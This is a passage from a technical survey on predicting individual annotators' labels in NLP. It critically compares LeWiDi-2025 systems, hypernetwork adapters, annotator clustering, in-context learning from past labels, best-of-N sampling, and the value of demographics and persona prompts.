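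To see what the vectors had captured, Mokhberian and colleagues added artificial annotators to each dataset, eight who always voted with the majority and eight who always voted against it. The two groups were clearly separated in a two-dimensional plot. But the contrastive loss would separate them even if the model couldn't predict their labels, and a constant preference can't turn a model that predicts the majority's labels into one that predicts the opposite. The plot therefore shows that the vectors record how often people agree with the majority, but not that the model uses this information well when predicting their labels.

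In LeWiDi-2025, the team LPI-RIT (Sawkar and colleagues) combined text and annotator information more flexibly by adapting a model called DisCo. DisCo joins the text's vector to the annotator's and passes them through further nonlinear layers, so an annotator's leaning can depend on the text. It predicts the annotator's label, the spread of labels for the item and the spread of that annotator's labels over all items. It can learn from the spreads even when a single label is uninformative.

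Despite the extra flexibility, the official entry, which represented annotators only by their identifiers, did worse than the most-frequent baseline on CSC, MP and Par. After the competition, the team replaced the identifiers with vectors made from descriptions of the annotators, such as age and nationality. This was one of several simultaneous changes behind the improvements on CSC and Par described above. On MP, the error rate fell only from 0.32 to 0.31. The team did not run full ablations, which remove one change at a time.

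Some of the improvement may be unrelated to annotators, since Sawkar and colleagues attribute part of the original system's error on Par to a mismatch in the label scales, which any version would have had to fix. The new design also can't distinguish between two people with the same description, because it gives them the same vector and therefore the same predictions. On the MP development data, the improved system correctly identified 116 of 803 ironic cases, up from 92, but it still predicted "not ironic" most of the time, much like the baseline.

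### Adapters generated for each annotator

A model can also adjust the text encoder itself for each person. Training a full copy of the encoder for everyone would be expensive, so Ignatev and colleagues used low-rank adapters, small additions to the encoder's weights. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapted version is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 768 rows and columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. In the study, *B* was 768 by 2 and *A* was 2 by 768, so the adapter needed only 3,072. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates both matrices from the annotator's identifier and the number of the layer:

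(*A*, *B*) = *H*(annotator, layer).

The encoder stays frozen, and training changes only the hypernetwork, which all annotators share. Each annotator has a vector that forms part of the hypernetwork's input. Because the adapters act inside the encoder, they can change how it processes a text and so represent leanings that depend on the item.

The next table compares the adapters with the older methods by macro F1, where higher is better. RB is a set of tweets, and annotators judged whether they found each one personally offensive.

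| Dataset and score | Majority-label classifier | Separate output layers | AART | Generated adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD, average per annotator | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| MD, pooled | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| EPIC, average per annotator | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 53.2 |
| EPIC, pooled | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| RB, average per annotator | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| RB, pooled | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 76.2 |

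Ignatev and colleagues took the scores for AART and the majority-label classifier from the earlier paper, but they used the same data split as that paper. The adapters beat AART by less than a point on MD, and on RB each method was ahead on one of the two scores. On EPIC, the adapters did worse for the average annotator than the majority-label classifier, which ignores annotators, even though their training settings had been chosen on EPIC's development data. On HS-Brexit, which has six annotators, the adapters' pooled F1 was 58.3, below the 64.6 of a majority-label classifier, though the adapters' score varied widely between runs.

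The adapters most clearly outperformed AART at predicting how much annotators would disagree about each item. Their predictions had a correlation with the true amount of disagreement of 0.42 on MD, 0.28 on EPIC and 0.66 on RB, compared with 0.37, 0.20 and 0.54 for AART. They did better on EPIC even though they were worse than AART there at predicting which annotator would give which label.

The main argument for the method is its small size. It trains about 5.6 million parameters, compared with about 125 million for AART, which retrains the whole encoder. Ignatev and colleagues also compare it with training a separate adapter for each annotator, which they estimate would take 660,000 parameters per person, or 540 million for 819 annotators. Most of the 660,000 probably belong to a classification layer that annotators could share. If the adapters change two matrices in each of the encoder's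 12 layers, as is common, they need only 24 × 3,072 = 73,728 parameters per person. On that count, separate adapters for EPIC's 74 annotators would need 5.5 million parameters, about as many as the hypernetwork, so the hypernetwork saves parameters when there are hundreds of annotators but not when there are dozens.

The method is slow because it has to generate the weights before using them. Ignatev and colleagues report 0.25 training steps per second, compared with 4 for an ordinary classifier. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With a higher learning rate or less dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), it often learned only to predict the most common label. Because its only information about annotators is their identifiers, it can't make predictions for someone new. Putting a new annotator's past labels in a language model's prompt avoids that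 problem.

### Clusters of annotators who agree

Clustering replaces individuals with groups, so that people with few labels share a model with others who label alike. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested this in May 2026 on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. For every two annotators, they calculated the agreement on the items both had labelled, usually as Cohen's kappa, and defined the distance between them as

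*D* = 1 − agreement.

The researchers then used *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group annotators who were close together. They set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators on any item, usually three. Within each cluster, they took a majority vote to get one label per item, and they trained one model or output layer per cluster instead of one per annotator.

In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, eleven annotators formed clusters of three, three and five. One annotator supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. The clusters had 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 training examples, so even the cluster with the fewest examples had nearly twice as many as the least active annotator.

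Belay and colleagues applied clustering to 15 datasets and compared it with individual modelling in three designs: separate models, one model with several yes-or-no outputs, and separate output layers. In each design, clusters had the higher macro F1 on 11 of the 15. (For two of the hate speech datasets, the scores differ between the paper's tables, which would make it 12 for separate models.)

Some of the largest gains come from comparisons with models that had learned almost nothing. If a label makes up a share *s* of the data, always predicting it gives an F1 of 2*s*/(1 + *s*) for that label and 0 for the others. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of the labels are neutral, so always predicting "neutral" gives a macro F1 of 26.5 over the three labels. One of the individual models scored exactly that, and its clustered version scored 66.3. In the Igbo hate speech data, 68%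 of the labels are "abuse", and the same calculation gives 27.0. An individual model scored exactly that too, compared with 87.6 for clusters. Clustering seems to have prevented failed training runs here, which is useful but doesn't show that it captured any annotator's perspective.

Belay and colleagues also did not test how well the clusters predict individuals. They combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and compared the result with the majority label. A model that used the clusters for perspectivist prediction would give every member of a cluster the same label, so the annotator-blind floor would still apply within each cluster.

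The method would be a poor fit for two of the LeWiDi-2025 datasets. In Par, the same four people rated everything, so the rule for the number of clusters would give each person their own cluster. In CSC, annotators who judged different authors have no items in common, so their agreement is undefined.

### Learning from annotators' explanations

Two people can choose the same label for different reasons, and a dataset with explanations contains evidence about those reasons. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, built a model in April 2026 that predicts the labels of each VEN annotator and writes an explanation in that person's manner. Its classifier joins three vectors, one for the text, one for the annotator's identity and one for their demographic profile:

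*z* = [*h*(*x*); *u*(*j*); *m*(*j*)].

A language model, Flan-T5, then writes the explanation. In one version, the model receives the classifier's probabilities as text in its prompt. In the other version, a small network called a bridge turns *z* into vectors that go in front of the prompt, which gives the language model more of the classifier's information about the annotator. The researchers trained both versions on the annotators' own explanations.

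They report a macro F1 of 92.3 for the version with the prompt and 93.9 for the version with the bridge, compared with 70.5 for NLP-ResTeam's 2025 system. Both versions matched an annotator's complete set of labels about 92% of the time. The explanations were less close to the originals, averaging 51 and 53 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. In one example, the version with the prompt copied the classifier's probabilities into its explanation.

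Sarumi and colleagues conclude that learning to explain substantially improves the predicted labels, but their design makes this hard to believe. In the bridge version, they froze the classifier before training the part that writes explanations, and in the prompt version, no training signal passes from the explanations back to the classifier, so the explanations could not have improved it in either version. The 2025 system is also a poor comparison because it used a smaller, frozen text encoder, while the new classifier fine-tunes a stronger one, DeBERTa. A fair test would compare the same DeBERTa classifier with and without explanations.

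The scores are also surprisingly high for this dataset. The best LeWiDi-2025 entry got about 81% of the VEN labels right, by the estimate given earlier, and the annotators upheld only 88.6% of their own labels when they reviewed them. One possible cause is leakage. The language model's training prompts included the annotator's true labels, and if the test prompts did too, the model could have repeated them.

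## Can a language model imitate an annotator from past labels in the prompt?

To some extent, it can. The two best teams overall in LeWiDi-2025, Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, both used in-context learning, which means steering a language model with examples in its prompt, without changing its weights for the case at hand. The examples here are items that the annotator labelled earlier. The method has five steps:

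1. Collect the annotator's earlier items and labels.
2. Choose some of them, because a prompt has limited room.
3. Put them in the prompt after a short description of the task.
4. Add the new item and leave its label blank.
5. Read off the label that the model fills in, or calculate the probability it gives to each possible label.

A prompt for the paraphrase task could look like this (the questions and ratings are made up):

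```
Rate how closely two questions paraphrase each other, from -5 to 5.
Here are some of my earlier ratings. Predict my next one.

"How do I bake bread?" / "How can I make bread at home?"    My rating: 4
"Is tea good for you?" / "Is tea bad for you?"              My rating: -4
"Why is the sky blue?" / "Who invented the bicycle?"        My rating: 0
"How tall is Mount Everest?" / "What do penguins eat?"      My rating:
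```

This person gave 0 to the other pair of unrelated questions, so 0 is the better prediction for the last pair, even though many people would rate it well below zero.

In symbols, the model estimates *p*(*y* | *x*, *E*(*j*)), where *E*(*j*) is the list of annotator *j*'s examples. The methods in the previous section store what they learn about a person in trained parameters. With in-context learning, that information can come entirely from the prompt, so the model can make predictions for a new annotator from only a few labels, without further training. But it has to process the examples again for every prediction.

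### Ten examples per annotator

Ignatev and colleagues, the DeMeVa team, showed the model ten examples per annotator and compared two ways of choosing them.

The first looks for past items that resemble the new one. The similarity *s* of two items is the cosine of the angle between their vectors from a text encoder. The most similar items may be near-copies of one another, so the team picked examples one at a time, each time taking the item *x* with the highest value of

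0.7 *s*(*q*, *x*) − 0.3 max *s*(*x*, *x*′),

where *q* is the new item and *x*′ runs over the examples picked so far. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.88 to the new item and 0.95 to an example that is already in the prompt. Its value is 0.33. Another candidate with similarities of 0.70 and 0.20 gets 0.43, so it goes in first.

The second way selects examples that match the annotator's label proportions, regardless of content. If an annotator labeled 30% of their items 0, about three of the ten examples have that label. The team expected this to work better on long rating scales, because the examples would show more of the annotator's habits.

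The table gives NAD for CSC and Par, and error rates for MP and VEN; lower is better for both. In the last two columns, the examples also included the annotator's written explanations, which only Par and VEN have.

| Model | Examples chosen by | CSC | MP | Par | VEN | Par, explained | VEN, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similarity | 0.175 | 0.294 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
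| GPT-4o | Label proportions | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Similarity | 0.205 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Label proportions | 0.201 | 0.392 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Similarity | 0.226 | 0.392 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Label proportions | 0.227 | 0.399 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Most-frequent baseline | | 0.238 | 0.316 | 0.36 | 0.34 | | |

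All three models beat the baseline on CSC, Par and VEN, and their error on Par was less than half the baseline's. On MP, the irony dataset, only GPT-4o beat the baseline. Ignatev and colleagues blame the other two models' poor support for some of the nine languages. This is plausible, but they don't give scores by language that would confirm it.

On CSC and MP, the method of choosing examples mattered much less than the model. Choosing examples by similarity worked better for all three models on MP and Par, though the gain on Par was only 0.01, on 50 test items. The team's expectation about rating scales therefore did not hold for individual labels. Choosing examples by label proportions did help with some soft labels. On CSC, it lowered GPT-4o's Wasserstein distance from 0.840 to 0.792 but hardly changed its NAD, so the predicted mix of ratings improved more than the match between each rating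 and the person who gave it. Explanations lowered the error in nine of twelve comparisons, though never by more than 0.02, and they made Llama worse on VEN.

Ignatev and colleagues also read some of the predictions. In Par, the models copied Ann3's habit of giving 0 to unrelated question pairs, especially when the examples were chosen by label proportions. They never predicted 0 for Ann1 and Ann2, who rarely use it. The models also reproduced weaker preferences, such as whether an annotator favours entailment or neutral in VEN.

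These observations show that the models treated the four annotators differently. However, a model could produce the right number of 0s just by repeating the proportions in its prompt. To imitate Ann3, it also has to assign the 0s to the right pairs, and the team doesn't report a separate score for that.

A common mistake was to predict that everyone would agree about items that look straightforward, such as the reply "How old are you?" in the exchange about old coins. The team suspects that the models follow common sense, perhaps because they were trained on human feedback, and suggests that language models may never be able to represent the full range of views.

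That conclusion goes too far, because the same label can be the best guess for every annotator even when they probably won't all agree. Suppose each of five annotators has a 30% chance of calling a reply ironic. The best prediction for each is "not ironic", although all five will give that answer only 17% of the time. Since the team recorded only the most probable label, its results can't show whether the model assigned a high probability to agreement or couldn't identify who would dissent. The coin example is still a misjudgment, because the model was wrong about most of the annotators.

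### Training a model to use the examples

DeMeVa used its models without further training. Sorensen and Choi trained theirs to learn from examples, and their system, Opt-ICL, won the competition overall. They started with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and proceeded in three stages.

First, they trained it on more than 40 datasets in which the answer varies between people or by chance, ranging from individual ratings of hate speech to baby names and coin flips. Every training text had the same format: a description of the task, then a series of items with their answers in random order. The model learned to predict only the answers. For a series of *n* items, the training loss is

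−Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all earlier items and answers),

summed over *i* from 1 to *n*. The model predicts the first answer without any examples, the second with one example, and so on. It can lower the loss by working out from the early answers what the later ones will be, which is the skill it needs for imitating an annotator.

Second, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on each competition dataset in the same way, with every series coming from a single annotator. Third, they filled each prompt with randomly chosen examples from the annotator's training labels, up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About 16 examples fit in MP, 29 in CSC and VEN, and 35 in Par. These make up nearly all of an annotator's training labels in CSC but less than a tenth in Par.

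Sorensen and Choi then calculated the probability of every possible label and, for the two rating scales, submitted the median. This was slow because the prompts were long. Predicting the 18,693 labels in the MP test set took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor, or about 4.5 seconds per label, though Sorensen and Choi did not try to make it faster.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, they removed them in turn. (Removing the annotators' demographic details made little difference.)

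| Version | CSC | MP | Par | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 12B | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Only one example from the annotator | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No fine-tuning on the target dataset | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No training on the 40 datasets | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Neither kind of training, 12B | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Neither kind of training, 1B | 0.219 | 0.341 | 0.308 | 0.429 |
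| Neither kind of training, 4B | 0.201 | 0.351 | 0.174 | 0.314 |
| Neither kind of training, 27B | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

Cutting the examples to one made the predictions significantly worse on all four datasets. The effect was largest on Par, where NAD rose by 0.097, or about one point on the scale. Par's annotators use the scale very differently from one another. Chen and colleagues found that any two of them rate the same pair 1.5 to 4.2 points apart on average. On MP, the extra examples corrected fewer than 2% of labels.

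Par was the only dataset for which the prompt included the annotator's identifier (the team left it out of the others by mistake). The model had been fine-tuned on each of the four identifiers together with that person's ratings, so it could have learned each annotator's habits. It still needed the examples, which suggests that it uses labels in the prompt much more readily than facts about a person stored in its weights.

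The loss of accuracy with one example could come from having less information about the task or less about the annotator. The task is less of a concern for the full system, which had already learned from fine-tuning how people in general label each dataset. On CSC, the examples also reveal how sarcastic the one author rated by the annotator tends to be. A cleaner test would fill the prompt with a different annotator's labels for the same items and measure how much worse the predictions become. Neither Sorensen and Choi nor Ignatev and colleagues report such a test.

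Fine-tuning on the target dataset helped on CSC and MP, which have tens of thousands of training labels. It made no significant difference on Par and VEN, and on VEN the full system had the highest error of the 12B versions that saw many examples. The training on 40 datasets, none of them about irony, helped significantly only on MP, and Sorensen and Choi don't know why.

Larger models were generally better, with the biggest improvement between 1 and 4 billion parameters. But on CSC and MP, where data were plentiful, the fine-tuned 12B model beat the 27B model without fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the 12B model only matched the most-frequent baseline of 0.316 on MP, even with about 16 examples per annotator. Past labels therefore seem to help little with irony unless the model is already good at judging the texts.

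### Do more examples help?

Sorensen and Choi left open whether prompts longer than 3,000 tokens would improve the predictions. Chen and colleagues tried between 3 and 50 examples on VEN and Par. With a small model, Qwen3 4B, accuracy on VEN was 0.46 with 3 examples, 0.53 with 5, 0.46 with 10, 0.57 with 40 and 0.54 with 50. On Par it stayed between 0.36 and 0.41. Accuracy did not improve steadily as examples were added. Differences of a few percentage points may be chance, since there were only 100 test items and four annotators.

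They also compared prompting with fine-tuning a separate adapter for each annotator on hundreds of that person's labels. The models had to write an explanation along with each label. The table gives the share of labels predicted correctly and, for Par, the average gap in rating points.

| Model | Method | VEN, correct | Par, correct | Par, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No examples | 0.315 | 0.207 | 3.19 |
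| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 examples | 0.380 | 0.273 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuned | 0.512 | 0.450 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 4B | No examples | 0.472 | 0.292 | 2.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50 examples | 0.535 | 0.407 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 4B | Fine-tuned | 0.638 | 0.450 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No examples | 0.495 | 0.325 | 2.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 examples | 0.598 | 0.408 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3 235B | No examples | 0.533 | 0.310 | 2.08 |
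| Qwen3 235B | 50 examples | 0.635 | 0.408 | 1.48 |

Always answering "neutral" would match about half of all VEN labels. By that standard, the smallest model learned nothing useful from 50 examples, and Qwen3 4B learned little. For small models, fine-tuning was clearly better. The largest model with 50 examples did about as well as the fine-tuned 4B model, except that it matched fewer Par ratings exactly. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the large models, so the comparison shows that on these two datasets size can make up for a lack of fine-tuning, but not which method is better at the same size.

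This study and DeMeVa's both tested Llama 3.1 70B. With 50 examples, the model's average gap on Par in this study corresponds to a NAD of 0.165. DeMeVa got 0.14 or 0.15 with ten examples. The test items and prompts were different, but the extra 40 examples brought no obvious benefit.

The model can also first summarise the examples in a written profile of the annotator's habits. Qwen3 4B did worse with only the profile than with the examples (0.492 against 0.535 on VEN, and 0.278 against 0.407 on Par). The largest model's accuracy rose to 0.655 on VEN and 0.430 on Par when it had both the profile and the examples. Habits such as Ann3's use of 0 are probably easier to convey through examples than through a description.

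Predicting someone's label is also easier than reproducing their reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave a second language model each predicted label and explanation, along with what the four annotators had written about the item, and asked it which annotator the prediction most resembled. When Qwen3 235B made the predictions with 50 examples, the second model picked the right annotator 29% of the time on VEN, where guessing would give 25%, and 48% of the time on Par. It did only slightly better with predictions from the fine-tuned 4B model, at 30% and 51%.

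### Does it help to ask several times?

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so running one several times may improve its predictions. Ruiz and colleagues, the BoN Appetit team, tested this with Qwen3 32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They described the item and had the model guess the labels from all of the item's annotators in one list, without showing it any past labels.

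They sampled ten outputs per item and compared the majority voting described earlier with best-of-*N*, which keeps one whole output. A second language model grades every reasoning step as great (1), okay (0) or bad (0), and best-of-*N* selects the output with the highest average grade.

| Method | CSC | MP | Par | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Majority voting | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
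| Best-of-*N*, chosen by grades | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Best-of-*N*, chosen with the true labels | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Voting brought small gains, and averaging the outputs improved the soft labels on all four datasets. Choosing by grades was hardly better than using a single output. A programming mistake is unlikely to explain this weak result, because the same procedure raised the share of correct answers in mathematics by 14% on one set of problems and 18% on another.

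Ruiz and colleagues suggest the cause is how developers train reasoning models. The training rewards correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic, not careful arguments about how different people would read a text. They found the models' reasoning about annotators vaguer, which makes it harder to grade. The models also wrote only about a tenth as much on these tasks as on competition mathematics.

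A more basic obstacle may be that sound reasoning leads to the right answer in mathematics, but doesn't reveal which label a particular person chose when two annotators have good reasons for different labels, as with entailment and neutral in VEN. A grader that knows nothing about the annotator then has no basis for preferring one output over another. Ruiz and colleagues, however, see no conflict in principle between grading steps and predicting disagreement, though they propose replacing the grades with labels such as "plausible" and "vague".

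The last row of the table is weaker evidence than they suggest that a better way of choosing among the attempts could achieve very good results. With ten attempts, some will be close to the truth by luck. If a program flips a coin for each of five annotators and repeats this ten times, its best attempt has an expected error rate of 0.17. On MP, which has about five annotators per item, the model's best attempts had an error rate of 0.18, so their low error is no evidence that the model's predictions reflected anything about the annotators.

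### Tests with newer models

All of these predictions came from models released in 2024 and 2025. No published study appears to report annotator-level scores for in-context learning with a 2026 model. Chen and colleagues, who published in May 2026, used a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only to judge which annotator an output resembled.

In *Seeing All Sides* (EACL, March 2026), Muscato, Li and colleagues tested four older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the four datasets of the 2023 competition and the Italian part of MultiPICo, which together cover English, Arabic and Italian. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to consider several perspectives, such as those of Muslim immigrants and of people from other backgrounds. In some versions, the model had to list one label per annotator.

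But the prompts contained no individual's labelling history, and the researchers converted the lists into soft labels before scoring them. The scores measure how well a model predicts the spread of opinions and the majority label, but not how well it predicts a specific annotator's label. Telling the models to consider several perspectives improved the predicted spread on all five datasets. Asking for a single label and using the model's probabilities worked best on the English data, while asking for a distribution or a list worked better on the Arabic and Italian data.

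Muscato and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of the models that teams fine-tuned for the 2023 competition. However, the best competition entries were more accurate on all four shared datasets, most clearly on Arabic sexism, with 83% against 44%. Muscato and colleagues got a better cross-entropy only on offensive tweets, 0.25 against 0.47, and that score is doubtful for the same reason as SafeWebUH's score on HS-Brexit. Annotators disagreed about 58% of the tweets, so even a perfect model should have an average cross-entropy of at least 0.29 on the full dataset.

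The largest recent comparison of perspectivist models, run by Lowmanstone and colleagues in October 2026, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. It left out direct prediction with language models because in preliminary tests this approach cost too much and was no better than existing methods.

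## Do an annotator's age, gender and nationality help?

Many datasets record each annotator's age, gender, nationality or education, so a model may be able to use these details even when it has none of that person's past labels. They are useful if people with similar backgrounds label items similarly.

Groups of annotators differ on average, especially when a text concerns social groups. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked demographically and politically diverse participants to rate how toxic posts were. Conservatives and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A constant offset for conservative annotators could not represent this, because their ratings were lower than others' for some posts and higher for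 others.

However, a list of someone's age, gender and nationality doesn't include attitudes such as political views and racist beliefs. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. They also cite a study in which demographics did not consistently explain differences in less socially charged tasks, including natural language inference, the task in VEN.

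### The ecological fallacy

A difference between group averages may not hold for a particular member of the group. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy, an idea that *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) traces to a 1950 paper by Robinson. For example, white annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but many individual white annotators may not.

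Suppose 100 women and 100 men label a post, and 45 of the women and 30 of the men call it hateful. The 15-percentage-point gap is statistically significant. But "not hateful" is still the best guess for both groups, so a model given each annotator's gender makes the same 75 mistakes as one without it.

If 55 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men call a post hateful, knowing an annotator's gender improves the predictions. A model without gender predicts "not hateful" for everyone and is wrong about 95 people. A model with gender predicts "hateful" for the women and "not hateful" for the men, and is wrong about 45 women and 40 men. This lowers the error rate from 0.475 to 0.425. The same 15-point gap between women and men would not improve the predictions if both groups had the same most common label.

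### How much of the variation does background explain?

In both versions of the example, gender explains about 2% of the variance in the labels. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found similarly low figures in real data. They fitted a regression to ten sets of annotations,

*y*(*x*, *j*) = *β* · *d*(*j*) + *u*(*x*) + *ε*,

where *d*(*j*) lists what the dataset records about annotator *j*, *u*(*x*) is the effect of the text and *ε* is everything else. The table shows the share of variance that each part explains in five of the ten, with voting in a US election for comparison.

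| Judgment | Annotator's recorded traits | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability (volunteers from 87 countries) | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Irony (EPIC) | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of online comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9% | | 28.1% |

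The toxicity dataset has the highest figure of the ten, 10.6%, but it also records attitudes and behaviour, so demographics alone would explain less. Even 10.6% is not much help for prediction, because it reduces the standard deviation of the errors by only about 5% (√(1 − 0.106) ≈ 0.95). For the presidential vote, the reduction is 47%.

The regression assumes that a trait has the same effect on every text. If conservatives rate some posts higher and some lower than other people do, the effects partly cancel out. The low figures therefore show that background rarely shifts someone's ratings overall, but it could still matter for particular texts. Hu and Collier call the regression a weak baseline.

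### Demographics as a substitute for a name

In LeWiDi-2025, the McMaster team added annotator details such as age, gender and nationality to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the team found the largest gains from nationality and ethnicity but noted the limitations of relying on such details.

These gains don't show that people of the same nationality label alike, because the competition only tests known annotators and a model can use a description to recognise a person. In Par and VEN, any detail unique to one of the four annotators identifies that person as reliably as a name.

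Two studies tried to separate group patterns from individual habits. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their baseline was the design with a separate output layer for each annotator. They added a layer for each demographic group between the text encoder and the annotators' layers. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups, which kept the extra layers but made the groups meaningless. The table gives macro F1, where higher is better.

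| Annotators | No group layers | True groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

None of the differences were statistically significant, and the shuffled groups had the highest average more often than the true ones. Without the control, the gain of about one point for the youngest annotators could have looked like an effect of age.

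The baseline had already learned from each annotator's labels, so the experiment shows only that group membership didn't improve predictions beyond what those labels provided. It also tested one attribute at a time, which would miss effects that depend on a combination, such as gender and education.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They gave the model either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with an identifier for the annotator, or with both.

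When the test annotators also appeared in the training data, the four attributes improved macro F1 on all five datasets. The annotator's identifier improved it much more, and adding the attributes to the identifier made no substantial difference. When the test annotators were new, the attributes barely improved macro F1 over using the text alone.

The explanation seems to be that many profiles belong to only one person. The categories allow 1,440 combinations of known gender, race, age group and education (3 × 10 × 12 × 4), while the intimacy dataset has 261 annotators. Sixteen of them are white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one is a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 who did not go beyond high school. Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators with unique profiles to those with the most common ones. The attributes helped most with the unique profiles and did not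 consistently help with the common ones, as one would expect if the model used the attributes to identify individual annotators.

Another possible reason they mention is that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly. The comparison of unique and common profiles can't rule this out. But if the model had learned how age or race affects ratings, it should have done better on new annotators too, and it didn't.

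The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved individual predictions, while models given annotator identifiers did worse than models given only the text. Identifiers only help if the model has enough labels from each person to learn from, so the two results may be compatible.

### When nothing else is known about the person

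Demographics have the most to add when a model has no labels from the annotator. The formula for partial pooling given earlier shows why. It pulled each annotator's estimated offset towards the population average, and a model that knows the person's group can pull it towards the group average instead:

estimated offset = *w* × own average deviation + (1 − *w*) × group average,

with *w* = *n*/(*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²) for *n* labels. Suppose the ratio *σ*²/*τ*² is again 4 and a group rates a quarter of a point higher than the population. The group then contributes 0.25 points to the estimate for someone without any labels, 0.125 after 4 labels and 0.03 after 30. Even the full 0.25 will often leave the predicted rating unchanged, because ratings are whole numbers.

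Demographics added little to Opt-ICL, whose prompts already contained the annotator's past labels. When Sorensen and Choi removed the demographic details, the error rate on MP rose from 0.289 to 0.295, the only significant change. On the other three datasets, the score changed by at most 0.003. A version with demographics but only one past label did worse than the version with more, so demographics didn't make up for the missing labels. They did not test demographics without any past labels.

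*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) compared a simple classifier with and without demographics on a large hate speech dataset. The comparison covered 1,400 random training and test splits, always with new annotators in the test set. The gain from demographics tended to be larger when annotators had disagreed little about the training texts and a lot about the test texts. A group's labeling habits are easier to learn from consistent labels, and they can explain more of the variation in test labels when annotators disagree.

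The gains were small. In four illustrative combinations of data and model, adding demographics changed ROC-AUC by −0.01, −0.01, +0.18 and +1.28 percentage points. In the best case, ROC-AUC was 64.73 with the text alone, 66.01 with the true demographics and 64.54 with shuffled ones, which suggests that the gain came from a real link between background and labels. However, the text model was weakest in this case, which Cai and Zafarani chose to illustrate favourable conditions.

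They then built a model that uses demographics only when the text leaves it uncertain. It computes the scores for the labels as

*z* = *z*(text) + *α* *r*,

where *r* is a correction based on the text and the annotator's background. The weight *α* is close to 0 when the text model is confident and rises towards 1 as it becomes less certain. On the same hate speech data, this raised the ROC-AUC of one text model from 87.07 to 87.39.

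### Can a language model play a persona?

A persona prompt describes a person and tells the model to answer as that person would. This method needs no training on labels, so its predictions rely on whatever associations between background and opinion the model already has.

Hu and Collier tested six language models with and without personas on 600 items from each of four datasets. Personas lowered the average error by 0.22 points on one five-point toxicity scale, 0.14 on another and 0.05 on politeness, and raised F1 for irony by 0.02. Most of the improvement came from the weaker models. On the second toxicity dataset, Llama 2 70B's average error fell from 1.70 to 0.91, while GPT-4's rose slightly from 0.70 to 0.74.

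Adding personas to the prompt raised the share of variance that Llama's predictions explained from 17% to 40%. In the regression, the traits explained only 3% of the variance in this sample, so Llama's improvement is too large to come from the traits. The longer prompt probably helped the model use the rating scale sensibly. A control with shuffled personas could have tested this, but Hu and Collier don't report one.

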